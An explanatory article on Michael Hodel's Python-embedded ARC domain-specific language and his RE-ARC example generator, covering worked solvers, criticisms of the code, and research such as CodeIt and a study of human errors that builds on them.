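# Michael Hodel's ARC domain-specific language and RE-ARC: open-source tools from the ARCathon community

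## ARC, the ARCathons and how Hodel's language solves a task

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a benchmark of small grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 as a test of general intelligence for people and machines. Michael Hodel, a student in Zurich, won a 2022 competition on it and then published two open-source tools. The first is a small programming language for ARC, with hand-written solutions to all 400 public training puzzles. He wrote it up in March 2023. The second, RE-ARC, generates new examples of the same puzzles. He released it in April 2024 as research, not as a competition entry.

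### The benchmark and the competitions

Each ARC puzzle, or task, has an unstated rule that turns input grids into output grids. The test-taker sees a few example pairs of input and output grids and must then produce the output for one or two new inputs. Ferré (2023), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models*, puts the average at 3.3 examples per task. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells. Each cell has one of ten colours, which the data files store as the integers 0 to 9 (0 is black, 3 is green, 4 is yellow). The test-taker has three attempts to get the size of the output grid and the colour of every cell right, with no partial credit. Of the 1,000 tasks, 400 are public training tasks and 400 are public evaluation tasks. The organisers keep the other 200 hidden.

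Two human testers scored 97% and 98% on the original hidden tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a later competition. Machine learning struggled for years, which Hodel (2024), in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, attributes largely to the great diversity of the tasks and the small number of examples for each. With only three examples, far too many rules fit for a neural network to identify the right one. Training on other tasks is of limited help, because a task that requires counting may follow one that depends on symmetry.

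For a long time the usual approach to ARC was program synthesis, which means automatically finding a program that fits the given examples and then running it on the new input. A general-purpose language such as Python allows too many programs to search through, so researchers write a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language built for one kind of problem. In a DSL for ARC, the built-in functions, or primitives, carry out operations that recur in the tasks, such as rotating or mirroring a grid. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the ARC competitions, describes the process as a search through possible combinations of these primitives. A DSL with too few primitives cannot express some rules, but each added primitive multiplies the number of candidate programs.

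Lab42 (2022), a non-profit AI laboratory in Davos, announced its opening during the World Economic Forum in May 2022 and said it aimed for human-level AI. It worked with Chollet to run two ARC competitions, the ARCathons of 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. ARC Prize (2024) later thanked the participants for bringing newcomers up to speed. Academia Raetica, a science association in the same Swiss canton, counted 118 registered teams for the first ARCathon. Hodel was the ETH Zurich student it reported as the winner.

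By Ferré's account, the winning entry solved 6% of the tasks, which was low even for the time. The winner of a 2020 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle had solved 20%, using many hard-coded primitives and brute-force search, and a combination of existing solutions had reached 29%. Lab42 had asked its teams for a new algorithm, which may explain part of the gap. An early version of the deep-learning method in *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) won the second ARCathon, and Hodel later joined MindsAI, the team behind it. In *A Neurosymbolic Model of Human Reasoning on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, LeGris, Lake and Gureckis describe recent systems as having reached human-level performance on the benchmark.

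Other participants published their methods too. James Ainooson's entry, which tied for fourth place in 2022 according to Vanderbilt University, used its own DSL, the Visual Imagery Reasoning Language (VIMRL). Ainooson, Sanyal and colleagues describe its 76 operations in *A Neurodiversity-Inspired Solver for the Abstraction & Reasoning Corpus (ARC)*. Fifty-one are simple functions, such as trimming a grid. The other 25 work out their own missing settings, such as which colour replaces which, by inspecting the task's examples while the program runs. The solver starts from an empty program and adds instructions until it has 200 candidates or 700 seconds have passed. It solved 111 of the 400 training tasks but only 45 of the 400 evaluation tasks, which the team had avoided looking at while designing the operations. *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI* (2024), by Simon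 Ouellette, another ARCathon participant, tests whether a neural network can guide a search towards programs whose structure differs from those it trained on.

### What the language consists of

Hodel had two aims for the ARC DSL, according to the project description that survives in Ecosyste.ms' *arc-dsl-llm*, an entry in an index of open-source software. The language should be expressive enough for programs that solve arbitrary ARC tasks, and it should be generic, with only a few primitives that are each useful for many tasks. The second aim matters because a language could solve 400 tasks with 400 primitives, one for each, and still be useless on a new task.

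Hodel ended up with 160 primitives, by the count of the software company Agemo. That is about twice as many as VIMRL has operations, though Hodel's mostly do less apiece. They fall roughly into these families:

| Family | Some primitives | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and logic | `invert`, `greater`, `both`, `flip` | negate a number, compare two numbers, logical "and", logical "not" |
| Collections | `merge`, `order`, `first`, `dedupe` | pool several sets into one, sort, take the first item, drop duplicates |
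| Whole grids | `hmirror`, `rot90`, `vconcat`, `canvas` | reflect, rotate, stack two grids, make a blank grid |
| Finding objects | `objects`, `partition` | split a grid into connected shapes, or into one object per colour |
| Measuring | `height`, `color`, `ulcorner`, `bordering` | return an object's height, colour or upper-left corner, or test whether it touches the grid's edge |
| Selecting | `colorfilter`, `sizefilter`, `extract` | keep objects of one colour or one size, or take the first item that passes a test |
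| Moving and drawing | `shift`, `fill`, `paint`, `cover` | move an object, colour some cells, draw an object, erase one |
| Functions on functions | `compose`, `fork`, `rbind`, `mapply` | build new functions, or apply one function to every item in a set |

The language is embedded in Python, and its values are ordinary Python values that can't be changed once created. A grid is a tuple of rows, and each row is a tuple of integers. A cell is a pair of a colour and a position, with the position given as row and column counted from zero at the top left. An object is a frozen set of cells, Python's unchangeable version of a set. For example, a single black cell in the third row and third column is the set containing `(0, (2, 2))`. Using unchangeable values has two practical benefits. Python only allows such values as members of a set, so freezing objects makes it possible to have a set of them.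 And since `fill` can't modify the grid it receives, it returns a new one and leaves every earlier result in the program unchanged.

A solver is a program in the DSL that solves one task. It is a Python function that takes an input grid `I` and returns an output grid `O`. Each line of its body makes exactly one function call and names the result `x1`, `x2` and so on. *Capturing Sparks of Abstraction for the ARC Challenge* (Andrews, 2024) relies on this regularity to parse the solvers automatically. The solvers contain no loops or if-statements. Instead, Hodel uses `apply` or `mapply` to apply a function to every element of a set, and a primitive named `branch` to choose between two values according to a condition.

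This is why the functions that build other functions matter so much. To treat every object in a set the same way without a loop, a solver needs the treatment itself as a value that it can pass along, and it has to assemble that value from existing primitives. The main tools for doing so are these:

- `compose(f, g)` gives the function that takes x to f(g(x)), and `chain(f, g, h)` does the same for three functions, giving f(g(h(x))).
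- `fork(f, a, b)` gives the function that takes x to f(a(x), b(x)). It runs two functions on the same thing and combines their results.
- `rbind(f, c)` takes a function of two arguments and fixes the last one, giving the function that takes x to f(x, c).

The solver for task 5521c0d9 uses two of them. In this task, each coloured block moves up by its own height. The solver first finds the blocks and erases them from the grid. It then builds a function that can move any block by the right amount, so the code doesn't specify the number of blocks or their heights. The line `x4 = chain(toivec, invert, height)` defines a function that calculates the move. For a block two rows tall, it takes the height, 2, negates it to get −2, and turns that into the vector (−2, 0), which means two rows up and no columns sideways. The next line, `x5 = fork(shift, identity, x4)`, defines the function that moves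 the block. In it, `identity` returns the block unchanged, `x4` supplies the vector, and `shift` moves the block by that vector. Finally, `mapply` runs `x5` on all the blocks and combines the moved cells into one set, and `paint` draws them on the emptied grid.

The repository contains the language and the solvers, but no program to search for solutions. In *arc-dsl*, a page of notes on the code, Santilli found only the primitives and manual solutions, with no program synthesis. A person worked out the rule for each of the 400 training tasks and wrote it down. The 400 solvers are therefore not a score on ARC and shouldn't be compared with the 6% that Hodel's entry achieved on tasks it had never seen. They do show that the primitives can express all 400 training rules, which meets the first of the two aims as far as those tasks can test it. The evidence is weaker for other tasks, since the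 training tasks were the ones Hodel was writing solutions for. VIMRL's fall from 111 tasks to 45 is a reason for caution, though that result depends both on whether the language can express a rule and on whether the search finds the program in time.

### Task 00d62c1b, line by line

In task 00d62c1b, the input grids show green outlines on black, and the rule is to fill every enclosed black area with yellow. The solver has six lines. A five-by-five grid is enough to show how it works, with every cell black except for a ring of eight green cells around one black cell.

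```
0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 3 0
0 3 3 3 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

The solver begins with `x1 = objects(I, T, F, F)`, which splits the grid into objects. `T` and `F` stand for true and false. The three settings, in order, require each object to have a single colour, treat cells that touch only at a corner as unconnected, and keep the background. On this grid, the function finds three objects: the black frame of 16 cells around the edge, the green ring of eight cells, and the single black cell in the middle.

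Both of the `F` settings are necessary. The function treats the most common colour, here black, as the background, so discarding the background would remove the cell that the solver has to find. If cells touching only at corners counted as connected, an outline with a missing corner would no longer enclose its interior. For example, without the green cell at the ring's upper left, the middle cell would connect diagonally to the outside.

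`x2 = colorfilter(x1, ZERO)` keeps only the objects of colour 0. The green ring drops out, and the frame and the middle cell remain.

Next the solver has to tell inside from outside, which it does by testing which black objects touch the edge of the grid. The primitive `bordering` performs this test, but it takes an object and a grid, while a filter needs a function that takes only an object. `x3 = rbind(bordering, I)` creates one by fixing the grid as `I`. This function returns true for the frame and false for the middle cell. The solver has to keep the objects that do not touch the edge, so `x4 = compose(flip, x3)` reverses the result. So far, both lines have only built functions, without acting on the grid or the objects.

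`x5 = mfilter(x2, x4)` runs that function as a test on each of the two black objects, keeps those that pass, and merges their cells into one set. The frame fails and the middle cell passes, so `x5` is the set containing `(0, (2, 2))`. If the grid had several green rings, the same line would collect the cells inside all of them.

Finally `O = fill(I, FOUR, x5)` returns a copy of the input in which every position in `x5` has colour 4, yellow.

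```
0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0
0 3 4 3 0
0 3 3 3 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

A person would probably describe the rule as "colour in the insides of the green shapes", but green appears nowhere in the program. The code selects black objects that do not touch the edge, a difference Andrews also notes. Both rules give the same output on this task, but they would differ on a grid where a red outline also enclosed some black cells, because the solver would fill those too. A task's examples rarely show which rule is correct.

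VIMRL handles a similar task, filling closed holes with yellow, in three lines. One operation finds the enclosed patches, a second recolours them, and a third draws them back onto the grid. The program is shorter because VIMRL has a ready-made operation for finding enclosed patches, while Hodel builds one from `bordering`, `flip` and a filter. The recolouring step also infers from the task's examples that black turns into yellow. A solver in Hodel's language receives only the input grid, so its writer has to specify yellow by hand. Hodel's approach uses simpler parts but produces longer programs, and a search would have to find all six lines in the right order. But `bordering` and `flip` can be reused in any task that depends on what touches the edge, or on the opposite of some test.

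### Faults in the code

The most thorough published criticism of the language comes from Martin Andrews of the Singapore company Red Dragon AI. In 2024 he rewrote it so that large language models could read it more easily, in preparation for having Google's Gemini explain the solvers. Andrews calls the original an "extraordinary contribution" and had planned only light changes, but he made more as he read more of the code.

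The first problem was the names, and he eventually renamed 85 functions. Some names are hard to understand without the documentation, such as `dmirror` for a reflection along a diagonal. Others clash with what a Python programmer expects. He renamed `fork` to `combine_two_function_results` because the old name confused the language model, though it may be obvious to functional programmers. He changed `color` to `get_color` because the model sometimes treated it as a variable. These problems only affect legibility, so a reader who has learned the vocabulary can ignore them.

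In Hodel's code a colour is just an integer, so `FOUR` can mean yellow in one line and the number four in another. Several solvers rely on this. Some assume that black equals zero or is smaller than red, some use a colour constant where they need a small number, and some compute one colour by doubling another. Solvers that use doubling return the right grid, but anyone reading them to learn the task's rule will find a multiplication that has nothing to do with it. Andrews separated the two uses throughout the solvers. To check the result, he shuffled the numbers behind the colour names and ran all the solvers again, which would expose any that still depended on a particular number. He acknowledges that he may have missed some edge cases.

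The third fault is in the type hints, the annotations in Python code that state what kind of value a function takes and returns. Python does not enforce them when a program runs, so a programmer has to test them with a separate checker. Hodel's code has type hints throughout, but it seems that nobody had run such a checker on them. Andrews corrected them until the checker pyright found no errors in the file of solvers, and added two functions to make the types clearer. Wrong hints are harmless to a person running the 400 solvers. But if a search program uses types to decide which primitive can follow which, a wrong hint can make it rule out a valid program or consider an impossible one.

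All 400 solutions still pass in Andrews's version, including on tasks that ARC's maintainers had since corrected. But when Santilli tried to run the original on a 2025 release of Ubuntu, it crashed in one of its own tests, apparently because of a change in Python 3.12. By then, another user's proposed change to the code had gone unanswered for more than a year.

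## Searching for and writing programs in the language

Hodel's repository has no search program, and blindly trying combinations of his 160 primitives soon becomes unmanageable. There are about 655 million ways to choose four in a row, before choosing their arguments. Many of these sequences can't run because one primitive returns the wrong kind of value for the next, but the number of candidates still multiplies with every added line, a problem known as combinatorial explosion.

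The problem appears even when the search starts from a correct program. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) generated every type-correct one-line edit of the 400 solvers. An edit could swap one argument, swap the primitive, replace everything to the right of the equals sign, or insert a new line that supplies an argument. This gave 16,661,032 candidates, or about 40,000 per solver. Generating and running them took roughly 16 hours on 52 processor cores. If a second edit offers about as many choices as the first, two edits give on the order of a billion candidates per solver, and running them all for the 400 solvers at the same speed would take decades. A search on a new task is harder still because it has no correct program to start from.

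### CodeIt: learning from wrong programs

*CodeIt* (Butt, Manczak and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model to read a task's example grids as text and write a program in Hodel's language. The team chose this language because Hodel had designed it from the training tasks alone. Some other ARC languages draw on the public evaluation tasks, which the team wanted to use as their test. The model, CodeT5+, has 220 million parameters and had already been trained on ordinary code.

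The 400 solvers alone make a small training set for a new language, so Butt and colleagues sampled 19,200 random mutations of them and kept those with valid syntax. A mutated program rarely does anything a puzzle designer would want, but it still turns input grids into definite output grids. The program, its inputs and its outputs form a training example from which the model can learn the syntax and what the primitives do.

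CodeIt then alternates between writing programs and learning from them. In each round, the model writes up to 24 programs for each of the 400 evaluation tasks. Correct programs are extremely rare at first, so a method that kept only those would have little to learn from. CodeIt avoids this problem with hindsight relabelling.

Suppose a task requires filling enclosed areas with yellow, and the model writes the six-line solver for 00d62c1b with `THREE` instead of `FOUR` in its last line. The program fills the areas with green, so it fails the task, but it correctly solves a different one with the same input grids, in which enclosed areas turn green. CodeIt replaces the target outputs with the ones the program produced and stores the result as a correct training example. Any program that finishes within the time limit can be used this way. For the evaluation tasks, CodeIt trains only on the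 example pairs, not on the hidden answers.

The drawback is that the store fills up with tasks that nobody needs to solve, and the model can forget the useful ones. CodeIt counters this with prioritized replay, which draws a stored program for training more often if it gets more of the real task's example outputs right. A program that solves two of three yellow examples therefore has a higher priority than the one that fills everything with green. In each round, the model trains on 90,000 examples from the store and 10,000 from the original and mutated solvers.

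After 100 rounds, CodeIt had solved 59 of the 400 evaluation tasks, or 15%. This was the best published result on the full set at the time, ahead of the 12% that Butt and colleagues cite for GPT-4. Recent human-level systems have scored far higher.

Butt and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. In the table, the first count includes every program found during the whole run, and the second includes only those the model wrote in the last round.

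| Version | Tasks solved by any program | Tasks solved in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Full CodeIt | 59 | 49 |
| No prioritized replay | 58 | 38 |
| Only one example pair shown per task | 51 | 34 |
| Learning from mutations instead of the model's own programs | 45 | 13 |
| No relabelling | 42 | 24 |
| No pretraining on ordinary code | 35 | 9 |
| No mutated solvers | 20 | 17 |

Removing prioritized replay barely changes the first count but lowers the second by 11, which is consistent with the model forgetting solutions it once knew. Removing the mutated solvers causes the largest drop in the first count. Part of this drop occurs because the count includes mutated programs that themselves solve evaluation tasks, but the last-round count also falls from 49 to 17. Butt and colleagues consider the mutations useful but not strictly necessary, because the model kept improving without them.

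Two simpler methods show how much Hodel's hand-written solvers contributed. Programs assembled at random from his primitives solved 6 evaluation tasks, while random mutations of his solvers, with the same number of samples and no language model, solved 42. Mutating the solvers with a procedure suited to the language therefore achieved most of the gain from 6 to CodeIt's 59. On tasks set aside for validation, CodeIt solved none whose solver was longer than 11 lines, though it often learned to use the right primitives.

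### Explaining the solvers and cutting them up

Andrews used the solvers as material for explanation. Language models in 2024 were poor at working out ARC tasks from the grids, so he gave Google's Gemini Flash the solution and asked it to explain what the code did. For each training task, the model received his more readable version of the solver, the documentation of the language, the grids, and a description of basic concepts such as objects, counting and symmetry. It had to produce four things:

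- the solver with comments on each block of code
- a version divided into reusable functions
- at least five general tactics that might help someone who didn't know the solution
- a description of the steps in human terms.

The dataset covers 377 tasks. The other 23 failed automatic checks, mostly because Gemini broke the rules for dividing up the code, for example by letting the new functions call each other. In a typical output, for task 00d62c1b, Gemini commented that the code "effectively selects the internal black objects", which is how a person would see the rule, and put that selection into its own function. But it wrongly described the shapes in the input grids as having no holes.

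Andrews wanted to bring a commercial model's insights to the ARC Prize competition, where entries had to run on limited hardware. A smaller model could train on the explanations or look them up while working on a new task. He did not measure whether any model solved more tasks with the data, so it is unknown whether this would help. Explaining a working program is also much easier than finding one.

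*Decomposing ARC Programs to Create Simpler Tasks* describes how to turn pieces of Hodel's solvers into new tasks. The method cuts a solver after a line that returns a grid containing everything the remaining lines need. The first part becomes a task with that grid as its output, and the second part a task with that grid as its input.

An example task in *MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) shows where such a cut could go. One solution crops the top-left quarter of the grid, recolours its pattern in the main colour of the whole input, and mirrors the result to the right and then downwards. A cut after the recolouring gives two simpler tasks, one that produces a small coloured pattern and one that mirrors it into a symmetrical picture. A cut after the cropping would fail, because the next step still needs the main colour of the full input. Some solvers have no place to cut, such as the one for 00d62c1b,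 where only the last line returns a grid.

Repeatedly cutting the original solvers produced 366 new tasks. Adding about 20,000 of CodeIt's mutations raised the total to 6,011 tasks, although these share only 3,634 distinct programs. The new programs are shorter on average, so they might serve as intermediate steps for a model that, like CodeIt, fails on long ones. No training result supports this yet, and the project lists testing whether solvers improve as future work.

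### Programs that reproduce wrong answers

The 16 million edits mentioned at the start of this section were a baseline in a psychological study. LeGris and colleagues wanted to find out what rule a person might have had in mind when giving a wrong answer to an ARC task. They hypothesized that many mistakes come from following a slightly altered version of the right rule, so a slightly altered solver should reproduce them.

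LeGris and colleagues started from a dataset of more than 1,700 people's answers to the 800 public tasks. They removed blank grids, copies of the given grids and answers within two cells of the correct one, which were probably slips. This left 7,402 wrong attempts on 723 tasks. For each distinct wrong answer, they gave a Gemini model the task, a correct solver and the wrong grid, and asked it to rewrite up to two, four or eight lines of the solver so that it would produce that grid. The model had five tries at each limit. They ran every edited program and kept only those that reproduced the person's answer, allowing for two stray cells on all but the smallest grids.

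In task b230c067, for example, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red. That program works for the first two examples but fails on the third.

The method reproduced 49.1% of the wrong attempts, or 42.7% without the two-cell allowance. On the training tasks it reproduced 52% with only 15 proposals per wrong answer, while all single-line edits together reproduced 26%. Many mistakes take several edits to the solver to reproduce, so trying every combination is impossible, but a language model can still make a good guess.

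The programs behind the mistakes were also simpler than the true rule. The procedure tends to shorten programs, because it replaces lines without adding any and then deletes those that no longer matter. LeGris and colleagues therefore ran a control in which Gemini edited the same solvers to produce the correct answer. On the training tasks, the error programs were 19.1% shorter than the original solvers, and the control programs were only 5.2% shorter. On the evaluation tasks, the figures were 24.3% and 2.7%. In one task, the solver has to find which of eight rotations and reflections fits the surrounding cells. Two of the common wrong answers came from programs that always apply the same one, which makes 14 lines of the solver unnecessary.

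Two open-weight language models made similar mistakes. The method reproduced between 51.5% and 62.8% of their wrong attempts, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. With less reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's errors matched even shorter programs. LeGris and colleagues interpret both sets of results as signs of settling for a good-enough rule. About a fifth of the human attempts they reproduced match a program that gets some but not all of the examples right.

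The method leaves half of the mistakes unexplained, and it probably misses cases where people made a rule too complicated, because its edits can't add lines. The program lengths also depend on how Hodel or Gemini happened to write each solver, and a short program in this language doesn't necessarily represent a simple thought. Some of the language's primitives only convert one type of value into another and have no obvious mental counterpart.

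Even if a program reproduces a person's answer, the person may have used a different rule. To check this, LeGris and colleagues made 148 artificial errors from known programs. With up to three edits, their method reproduced all but one of the wrong grids, but it recovered the original program only about two-thirds of the time.

### Does the language reach beyond the training tasks?

The 400 solvers do not show whether Hodel's primitives suffice for other tasks, and an earlier case gives some reason to doubt that they do. According to Butt and colleagues, the winner of the 2020 Kaggle contest got poor results from a language based on the training tasks and did better after adapting it to the evaluation tasks.

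The best evidence on Hodel's language is a by-product of LeGris and colleagues' study of mistakes. They also needed correct solvers for the evaluation tasks, and Hodel had not written any. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the language's documentation and five training tasks with their solvers, and asked it to write a program that solves a new task. The standard prompt left out the test output, so the model could not write a program that just outputs the known answer. With five tries per task, it wrote correct programs for 361 of 392 evaluation tasks, or 92%.

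This is strong evidence that the language is expressive. Each program shows that the existing primitives are enough for its task, and the true share could be higher than 92%, since Gemini may have missed solutions to the other 31. The evaluation tasks had been public since 2019, so the model may have seen them or their solutions in training. That hardly matters for expressiveness, because a working program still shows that the language can express a solution. However, a few of the programs might get the given examples right without implementing the full rule.

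The result does not show that searching for programs in the language is easy, because Gemini did not have to search through combinations of primitives. It could work out the rule by other means, or remember it, and then translate it into Hodel's language. Because the tasks are old, Gemini may have seen them before, which would make 92% a poor estimate of how often it could solve new ones. The figure is also weak evidence of how it would do on ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks are harder.

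However, comparing this result with CodeIt's shows that CodeIt had the primitives it needed for most of the tasks it failed but did not find the right combination. Both projects used the same language and nearly the same evaluation tasks. Programs existed for at least 361 of these tasks, and CodeIt solved 59.

Another objection is that ARC is a poor test of a system that is given a rich set of primitives. In *Summer of ARC-AGI Part 1*, Agemo says it was tempted by Hodel's language but wanted a system that learns new primitives as it goes. It argues that, by Chollet's definition, the intelligence in a hand-built language belongs to the engineer. This is a fair point about what a high score would mean, and Butt and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in CodeIt, which relies on Hodel's language and solvers. The objection matters less for the study of mistakes, where the language is only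 used to describe other people's rules.

### Alternatives from Ferré and Ouellette

Sébastien Ferré, a computer scientist in Rennes, argues that brute-force search "cannot be a solution" to ARC, and names Hodel's winning ARCathon entry as an example of the approach. The number of candidate programs grows so fast that such searches often stop at a depth of three or four. They also have almost nothing to guide them, because they usually compare a candidate's output with the target only once the program is complete. An intermediate grid can differ from the target in size and colours and still be a correct step towards it.

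Ferré's own system, MADIL, breaks both grids into parts instead. In the task with the mirrored quarter, it describes the input as a background colour, a separator colour and four smaller grids, one of which contains a pattern. It describes the output as the same pattern in the separator colour, unfolded symmetrically. It then only has to match the parts. MADIL favours descriptions that compress the grids most. Its patterns can both take a grid apart and build one, so it can work from the input and the output at once.

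MADIL's search finds complex solutions in under a minute on one processor. Ferré's criticism of brute force is convincing, but MADIL has so far solved hardly more tasks than Hodel's entry. It solved 7% of the hidden tasks at ARC Prize 2024, with two attempts per test grid. Hodel's entry, which had three attempts, solved 6% in 2022 on what Ferré describes as the same private set.

Simon Ouellette built his own languages and did not cite Hodel's in either of his two papers. *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI* describes his first system, GridCoder, which used a neural network to rank programs made from large, specialised operations, such as taking the left half of a grid. The first version of its language could express solutions to only 29 of the 400 evaluation tasks, and GridCoder found 23 of them. The search worked well but the language covered very little, which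 is the reverse of CodeIt's situation. Even with 98 primitives, GridCoder solved only 8.25% of the evaluation tasks and 1% of the hidden ones. Ouellette concluded that his language was "too high-level and specific".

GridCoder also had trouble with programs whose structure was new to it. It could tile a grid four times in a row but not five, because its training data contained no fivefold tiling. It solved one of ten tasks chosen for their unfamiliar structure. When Ouellette let it restart from the output of one of its own partial programs, it solved eight.

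That result led to the design of GridCoder 2, described in Ouellette's *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (2025). GridCoder 2 runs each step as soon as it is written and gives the output to the network before the network chooses the next step. To make this possible, Ouellette created a new language of smaller operations in which every step returns a value that the network can take as input. In Hodel's solvers, some lines return only a function, as `x3` and `x4` do in the solver for 00d62c1b.

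Ouellette trained GridCoder 2 on 14 simple tasks and tested it on seven others that combine the same operations in new ways. It solved 80% of the test cases, compared with 43% for the first GridCoder, though the two systems also use different languages. Without search, the same network solved 10%. GridCoder 2's language is still very limited on real ARC tasks, partly because it cannot detect objects. It can express solutions to at most 18 of the ARC-AGI-2 training tasks, and GridCoder 2 solved 15 of those.

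## How RE-ARC generates and checks new examples

Hodel built RE-ARC (short for "Reverse-Engineering the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus") because he saw many attempts to solve ARC but few basic experiments on how systems learn from it. The simplest experiment he proposes is to train a separate model for each task on a fixed number of examples, test it on unseen examples of the same task, and compare learning methods by their average score over all 400 tasks. The original tasks have far too few examples for this.

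Such an experiment measures within-task generalization, the ability to solve new examples of a task the model has trained on. Hodel thinks across-task generalization, the ability to solve tasks with different rules, is much more relevant to ARC. He doubts that within-task results could show which approaches suit ARC, but thinks they could still give useful insights.

### Building examples from the ground up

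Hodel rejected the easiest way to get more examples, which is to alter existing ones by, for instance, rotating the grids or swapping colours, because it adds little variety and can break a task's rule. In task 00d62c1b, where enclosed black areas turn yellow, the rule still holds if both grids are rotated by a quarter turn. In 5521c0d9, where each block moves up by its own height, the same rotation breaks the rule because the blocks then move sideways. Swapping yellow and red is safe in 5521c0d9 but breaks 00d62c1b, because the enclosed areas would then turn red. Even a rotation that preserves the rule leaves the number and sizes of the shapes unchanged.

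For each task, RE-ARC has a separate generator, a Python function that returns one new example every time it runs. Each generator uses the primitives of the ARC DSL and Python's standard random module. The median generator has 40 lines of code, with 22 calls to primitives and 10 to the random module.

A generator starts by sampling values for whatever the rule leaves free, such as the size of the grid and the number of objects. Hodel tried to make each generator vary everything the rule doesn't fix, even if it is the same in all the original examples. He also tried to sample unrelated values separately, so a tall grid can be narrow or wide, and to draw each value from as large a range as is reasonable. If the number of objects is free, for example, some examples have one object and others have very many.

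The generator then makes the objects. To make a random shape, it typically picks a number of cells, starts from one cell and adds neighbouring cells until it reaches that number, staying within a maximum height and width. It then colours the shape.

The generator must also place the objects on the grid. One method is rejection sampling, in which the generator picks a free location at random, checks whether the object would cover something it shouldn't, and tries again if it would. On a 10-by-10 grid, for example, a 3-by-3 square has 64 possible positions. If another such square already sits near the middle, 25 of those positions overlap it, so about six in ten attempts succeed. On a crowded grid, nearly all attempts would fail. For such cases, Hodel's generators first list the positions that are certain to work, then choose one.

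Many generators build the input and output grids together, placing an object on the input and immediately drawing its transformed version on the output, so they never have to work out the rule from a finished grid. When a rule is easier to program in reverse, the generator usually makes the output first. For example, if a task shrinks an enlarged picture back to its original size, the generator can draw the small picture and enlarge it to get the input. Randomly coloured cells would almost never form a properly enlarged picture.

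Some generators rotate or mirror both grids as a last step. This is safe because Hodel decided for each task whether its rule depends on direction.

Hodel kept ARC's limits of ten colours and 30 by 30 cells, and sometimes left out unusual cases to keep the code simple or fast, or to preserve the spirit of a task. Every generator can produce at least 10,000 different examples, and most can produce far more. *RE-ARC*, the project's description, lists a download with 1,000 checked examples for each of the 400 tasks. For the median task, the code produces about 1,000 distinct, checked examples per second.

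### What the verifiers check

There are too many examples to check by eye, and people make careless mistakes on complicated grids. Hodel therefore wrote a verifier for each task, a program in the ARC DSL that computes the output for any valid input grid. RE-ARC runs the verifier on each new example's input and keeps the example only if the result matches the generator's output. The median verifier makes 18 calls to primitives. Many verifiers build on his earlier solvers but have to handle more varied grids.

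Suppose a generator for the filling task places several green outlines so close together that they enclose an extra patch of black between them. If it colours only the inside of each outline, its output is wrong, because the extra patch should be yellow too. The verifier does fill that patch, so the two grids differ and RE-ARC discards the example.

The verifiers also solve the original ARC examples, with exceptions in 11 of the 400 tasks:

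- In five tasks (a8d7556c, 6cf79266, 469497ad, 9edfc990 and e5062a87), the original examples contained errors or Hodel slightly changed the rule. His code includes a function that corrects the original grids, from one cell in 9edfc990 to eight cells across two examples in e5062a87.
- In six tasks (97a05b5b, 4290ef0e, 7e0986d6, 53b68214, 29ec7d0e and a64e4611), the verifier fails on one original example each. Hodel does not explain why.

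When a generator and a verifier agree, two programs have computed the same output in different ways, so an accidental error is unlikely. Their agreement does not prove that either program follows the rule the task's designer intended. Hodel wrote both, so they can contain the same misreading. The solver for 00d62c1b would also fill red outlines. If a generator drew and filled them too, a verifier based on that solver would accept every example, even if the designer did not mean the rule to cover red.

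Hodel defines each generalized task as the set of examples that its generator can produce and its verifier confirms. He acknowledges that the verifier may fail on other examples that a person would consider part of the task, and on some that the generator produces. It may also work on examples that the generator cannot produce. The filter can therefore remove correct but unusual examples along with faulty ones.

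Agreement doesn't guarantee that people can solve the examples either. Hodel wanted most people who had seen only the original examples to be able to solve any generated one within three guesses, but he doesn't report testing this with people.

### Controlling and measuring difficulty

Hodel assumes that an example is usually harder if it has more rows, colours, objects or other elements. Each generator accepts a lower and an upper difficulty bound between 0 and 1, which restrict each of these quantities to the corresponding part of its range. In Hodel's example, if a grid can be 1 to 30 rows high, the bounds [1/3, 1] restrict its height to between 10 and 30, though the rounding in his code makes the minimum 11. If a task allows two to five objects, the bounds [0, 1/2] restrict it to two or three.

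A researcher could use this to train a model on examples generated with the bounds [0, 0.5] and test it on examples from [0.5, 1]. Narrower bounds soon cause problems, because a quantity with few possible values may have none within them. Some quantities also limit each other, since a small grid has no room for many objects, and a grid can't have both the most objects and the largest ones.

Hodel therefore suggests also sorting or filtering examples after generating them, and supplies two scores for doing so. One is the average of the random difficulty values drawn while making the example. He calls it heavily flawed, partly because it includes draws from failed attempts and gives the size of a single object as much weight as the number of objects. The other, PSO-Difficulty, uses only the finished grids:

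(P/1800 + S/10 + O/P) / 3

P is the number of cells (pixels), S the number of different colours (symbols) and O the number of objects. An object here is a group of cells of one colour connected horizontally or vertically. Two maximum-size grids have 1,800 cells in total, which suggests the formula covers the input and output together.

On that assumption, the five-by-five puzzle with the green ring has 50 cells, three colours and six objects (a frame, a ring and a middle cell in each grid). The table compares it with the same ring on a 30-by-30 black background and with an example in which a single cell changes colour.

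| Example | P/1800 | S/10 | O/P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring on a 5×5 grid | 0.028 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Same ring on a 30×30 grid | 1 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.43 |
| One cell that changes colour | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 |

The extra background nearly triples the ring puzzle's score, though the rule is no harder. The single cell scores almost as high because it has one object per cell, the highest possible density. The formula measures size, colours and clutter, which don't indicate how hard a rule is to discover. It is more useful for comparing examples of the same task, where the rule stays constant, though a larger empty background still raises the score. Hodel presents both scores mainly as inspiration and recommends choosing a measure to suit the experiment.

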